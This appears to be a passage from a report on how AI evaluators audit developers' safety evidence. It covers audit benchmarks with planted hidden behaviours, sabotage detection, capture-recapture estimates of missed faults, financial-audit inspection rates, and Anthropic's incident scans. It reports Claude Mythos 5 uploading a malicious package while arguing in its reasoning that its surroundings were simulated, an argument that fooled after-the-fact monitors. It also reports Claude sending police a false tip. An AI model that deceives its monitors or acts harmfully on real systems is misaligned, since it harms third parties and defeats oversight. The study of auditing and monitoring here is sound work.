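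Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the most effective additional tool, which used another model to write a wide range of prompts.

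The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool made little difference on models that had learned it from examples and then received the toughest training against confessing. So an auditor's score applies only to the kind of fault that was planted, and accidental faults could be easier or harder to find.

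*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise that most closely resembles an evaluator's work on a developer's evidence. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 versions with deliberate faults meant to change the conclusions. Twenty-five auditors examined these projects one at a time. They had a log of the work, help from AI systems, permission to run experiments and 90 minutes of active working time.

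Auditors who encountered a planted fault fully identified it 17% of the time and partly identified it another 9%. Between three and six people audited each project, yet they missed 16 of the 33 faults entirely. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32%, though the sample was too small to be sure it was better than the humans. Thirteen faults were not fully identified in any human or AI report. Evaluators who have several weeks, or more experience than some of these auditors, might do better. One person designed all the faults, and another saboteur's might have been easier to find.

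The auditors also raised many false alarms. If an alarm is any estimated chance of sabotage above 54%, they raised one in 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. Suppose a developer audits 10,000 projects, of which 100 contain sabotage. Auditors with these rates would flag about 51 of the sabotaged projects and about 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged projects would contain sabotage, so such a flag justifies a further test but not an accusation.

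### Planting faults in a real review

A developer and an evaluator could run a small exercise of this kind during a real review. Someone outside both teams would copy part of the evidence and insert ten faults into the copy, such as a mislabelled transcript, a deleted test run or a percentage calculated from the wrong total. This person would leave a sealed list of the faults with the board's safety committee and reveal them before anyone decides on the release. The contract should mention that such exercises may happen. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds a planted fault could reasonably conclude that the developer had tried to deceive it.

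The organiser must also avoid making the test too easy. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested AI reviewers on 21 known software bugs without showing them the repairs. Claude Mythos 5, reviewing the code as an agent, found 11 bugs when it had to work out which rules the program should obey, and 20 when the researchers told it which rule to check. Opus 5 and its successors also remembered at least eight of the ten bugs made public by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 made public later. Planted faults should therefore be new, and the reviewers should get no hint of where to look.

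Ten faults give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers detect such faults. If they find seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If they find 35 of 50 over five reviews, the range narrows to about 55% to 82%.

### Estimating missed faults from two reviewers

A developer can also estimate how many faults its reviewers missed without planting any. Two reviewers examine the same evidence separately. One finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first reviewer has therefore found 6 of the second reviewer's 10 faults, or 60%. If those 10 are a fair sample of all the faults, the first reviewer has probably found about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 20:

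12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals, and software engineers adopted it in the 1990s for inspections, in which several people read a program or design document and look for defects. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) studies the version for exactly two inspectors. The method's main use in inspections is to help a team decide whether to inspect a document again.

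The calculation assumes that both reviewers see the same version of everything, that they do not talk until both lists are final, and that every finding is real. If two of the first reviewer's 12 findings were false alarms that the second reviewer did not share, the estimate should be 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17. Someone also has to decide which findings describe the same fault, and a single decision can change the estimate noticeably. With an overlap of 5 it rises to 24, and with 7 it falls to about 17.

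The least realistic assumption is that faults one reviewer finds easily are no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both reviewers tend to notice the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, so their overlap is large and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 40 faults, 20 of which are visible only in training records that neither reviewer received. If the reviewers found 12 and 10 faults, with 6 in common, they would estimate that they had missed 4 when they had missed 24.

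Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam write in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that software work does not fully meet the assumptions of capture-recapture, so the method underestimates the number of remaining faults. In their experiment, a correction based on past experience improved the estimates. The error can be large. One project audited for Shenoy and colleagues contained six planted faults. All five auditors at least partly identified the same serious one, and four of them found nothing else. Any two of those four would have estimated the total number of faults as 1 × 1 / 1 = 1 and concluded that they had found everything.

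When two reviewers have similar training and access, it is therefore safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate can be too high if the reviewers divide the work, because one who reads code and one who interviews staff will have few findings in common. It is better to choose people with different backgrounds and let both examine everything. An external evaluator should write down its objections before reading the internal team's review anyway, and those objections provide the second list.

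### How financial audit inspects its auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of each large accounting firm's audits every year and checks, among other things, whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions. At the four largest firms, inspectors found a serious lack of evidence in 26% of the audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Bill Flook of Checkpoint News reports 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

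Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% the year before. These auditors have long experience, detailed standards and a legal duty to do the work properly. Evaluators of AI systems have far less experience and few agreed standards, so there is little reason to assume that they do better.

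A deficient audit does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte, where it found three deficient audits among 64. Deficiency rates also do not describe a typical audit. The Center for Audit Quality represents the profession and so has an interest in this argument, but it is right that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so the results may not be comparable between firms or years.

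It is also unclear why the rate at the four largest firms fell so far in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of a drop that large arising by chance at 1 in 14,000, and if the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. The firms may have improved, but the government had also replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. Firms receive a draft report and have 30 days to challenge its findings in private, so the published rate may leave out faults that inspectors found. The same inspectors faulted about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton. This is evidence against a general loss of rigour, but it is consistent with leniency towards the most powerful firms. The blog's explanation is speculative because the law keeps the process confidential.

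So a low rate of deficiencies is ambiguous in the same way as a clean audit. A body that inspected AI evaluators could reduce the ambiguity by choosing some reviews at random and others because they looked risky. The random sample would make its results comparable from year to year. It could also publish how many findings it dropped after the evaluator objected. It should repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, because inspectors who only read an evaluator's files can't find faults that don't show up there.

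### The incident that Anthropic's first scan missed

Anthropic's search for break-ins by its own models provides an unplanned test. Anthropic confirms in its September report that the first scan missed one of the four incidents, which was discovered only when staff gathered transcripts for METR.

The missing incident was not in the roughly 141,000 transcripts in that scan, so reading them more carefully would not have helped. The company had used AI agents to search because there was a lot of material and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly, and the agents overlooked the set of transcripts that contained the incident. A reviewer can find such a gap by asking for a complete inventory of records and comparing it with the list of those searched.

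In the wider search that followed, a first pass over about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and sent 9.2 million to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding the known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

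The search may also share a blind spot with the models it examined, since Claude was reviewing Claude's transcripts. Anthropic found an example when it tested its monitors on the incidents. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while insisting in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Monitors that read this reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's argument. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

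In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. Anthropic discovered the cases in late September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, and the police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic rates these cases as significantly less severe than the break-ins, so they do not contradict the result of the wider search. But they show that this result did not mean Claude had done nothing else wrong on the internet.

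Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release tests showed no sign of misbehaviour this serious. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, but it has since added such tests. After an incident, any developer could add the tests it had been missing, then check whether its reviewers would catch a disguised version of the fault.

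### What to record at each review

The entries below describe an imaginary review. The evaluator can fill in most of them when it finishes, and the board should see them next to the evaluator's conclusions.

| Measure | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Planted faults found, and harmless decoys wrongly flagged | 7 of 10 faults; 2 of 10 decoys |
| Faults found by two reviewers working separately | 12 and 10, with 6 in common; probably at least 4 missed |
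| Records examined, and how the reviewers chose them | 2,000 of 40,000 transcripts, drawn at random; nothing from before March |
| Results that a second evaluator repeated | 18 of 20 matched |
| Changes that followed from the review | One claim withdrawn, three new tests, release delayed by nine days |
| Faults discovered within a year of the review | Two: one in records the developer had not supplied, one in a transcript the reviewers had read |

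The last entry is the best evidence because it concerns real faults, but the reviewers will probably be working on another model by the time it can be completed. The developer should name someone outside the reviewed team to complete it after six and twelve months. That person should record why the review missed each fault, because the remedy depends on the reason. Future reviews need better access if the reviewers lacked a record, and more time or different reviewers if they overlooked a transcript.
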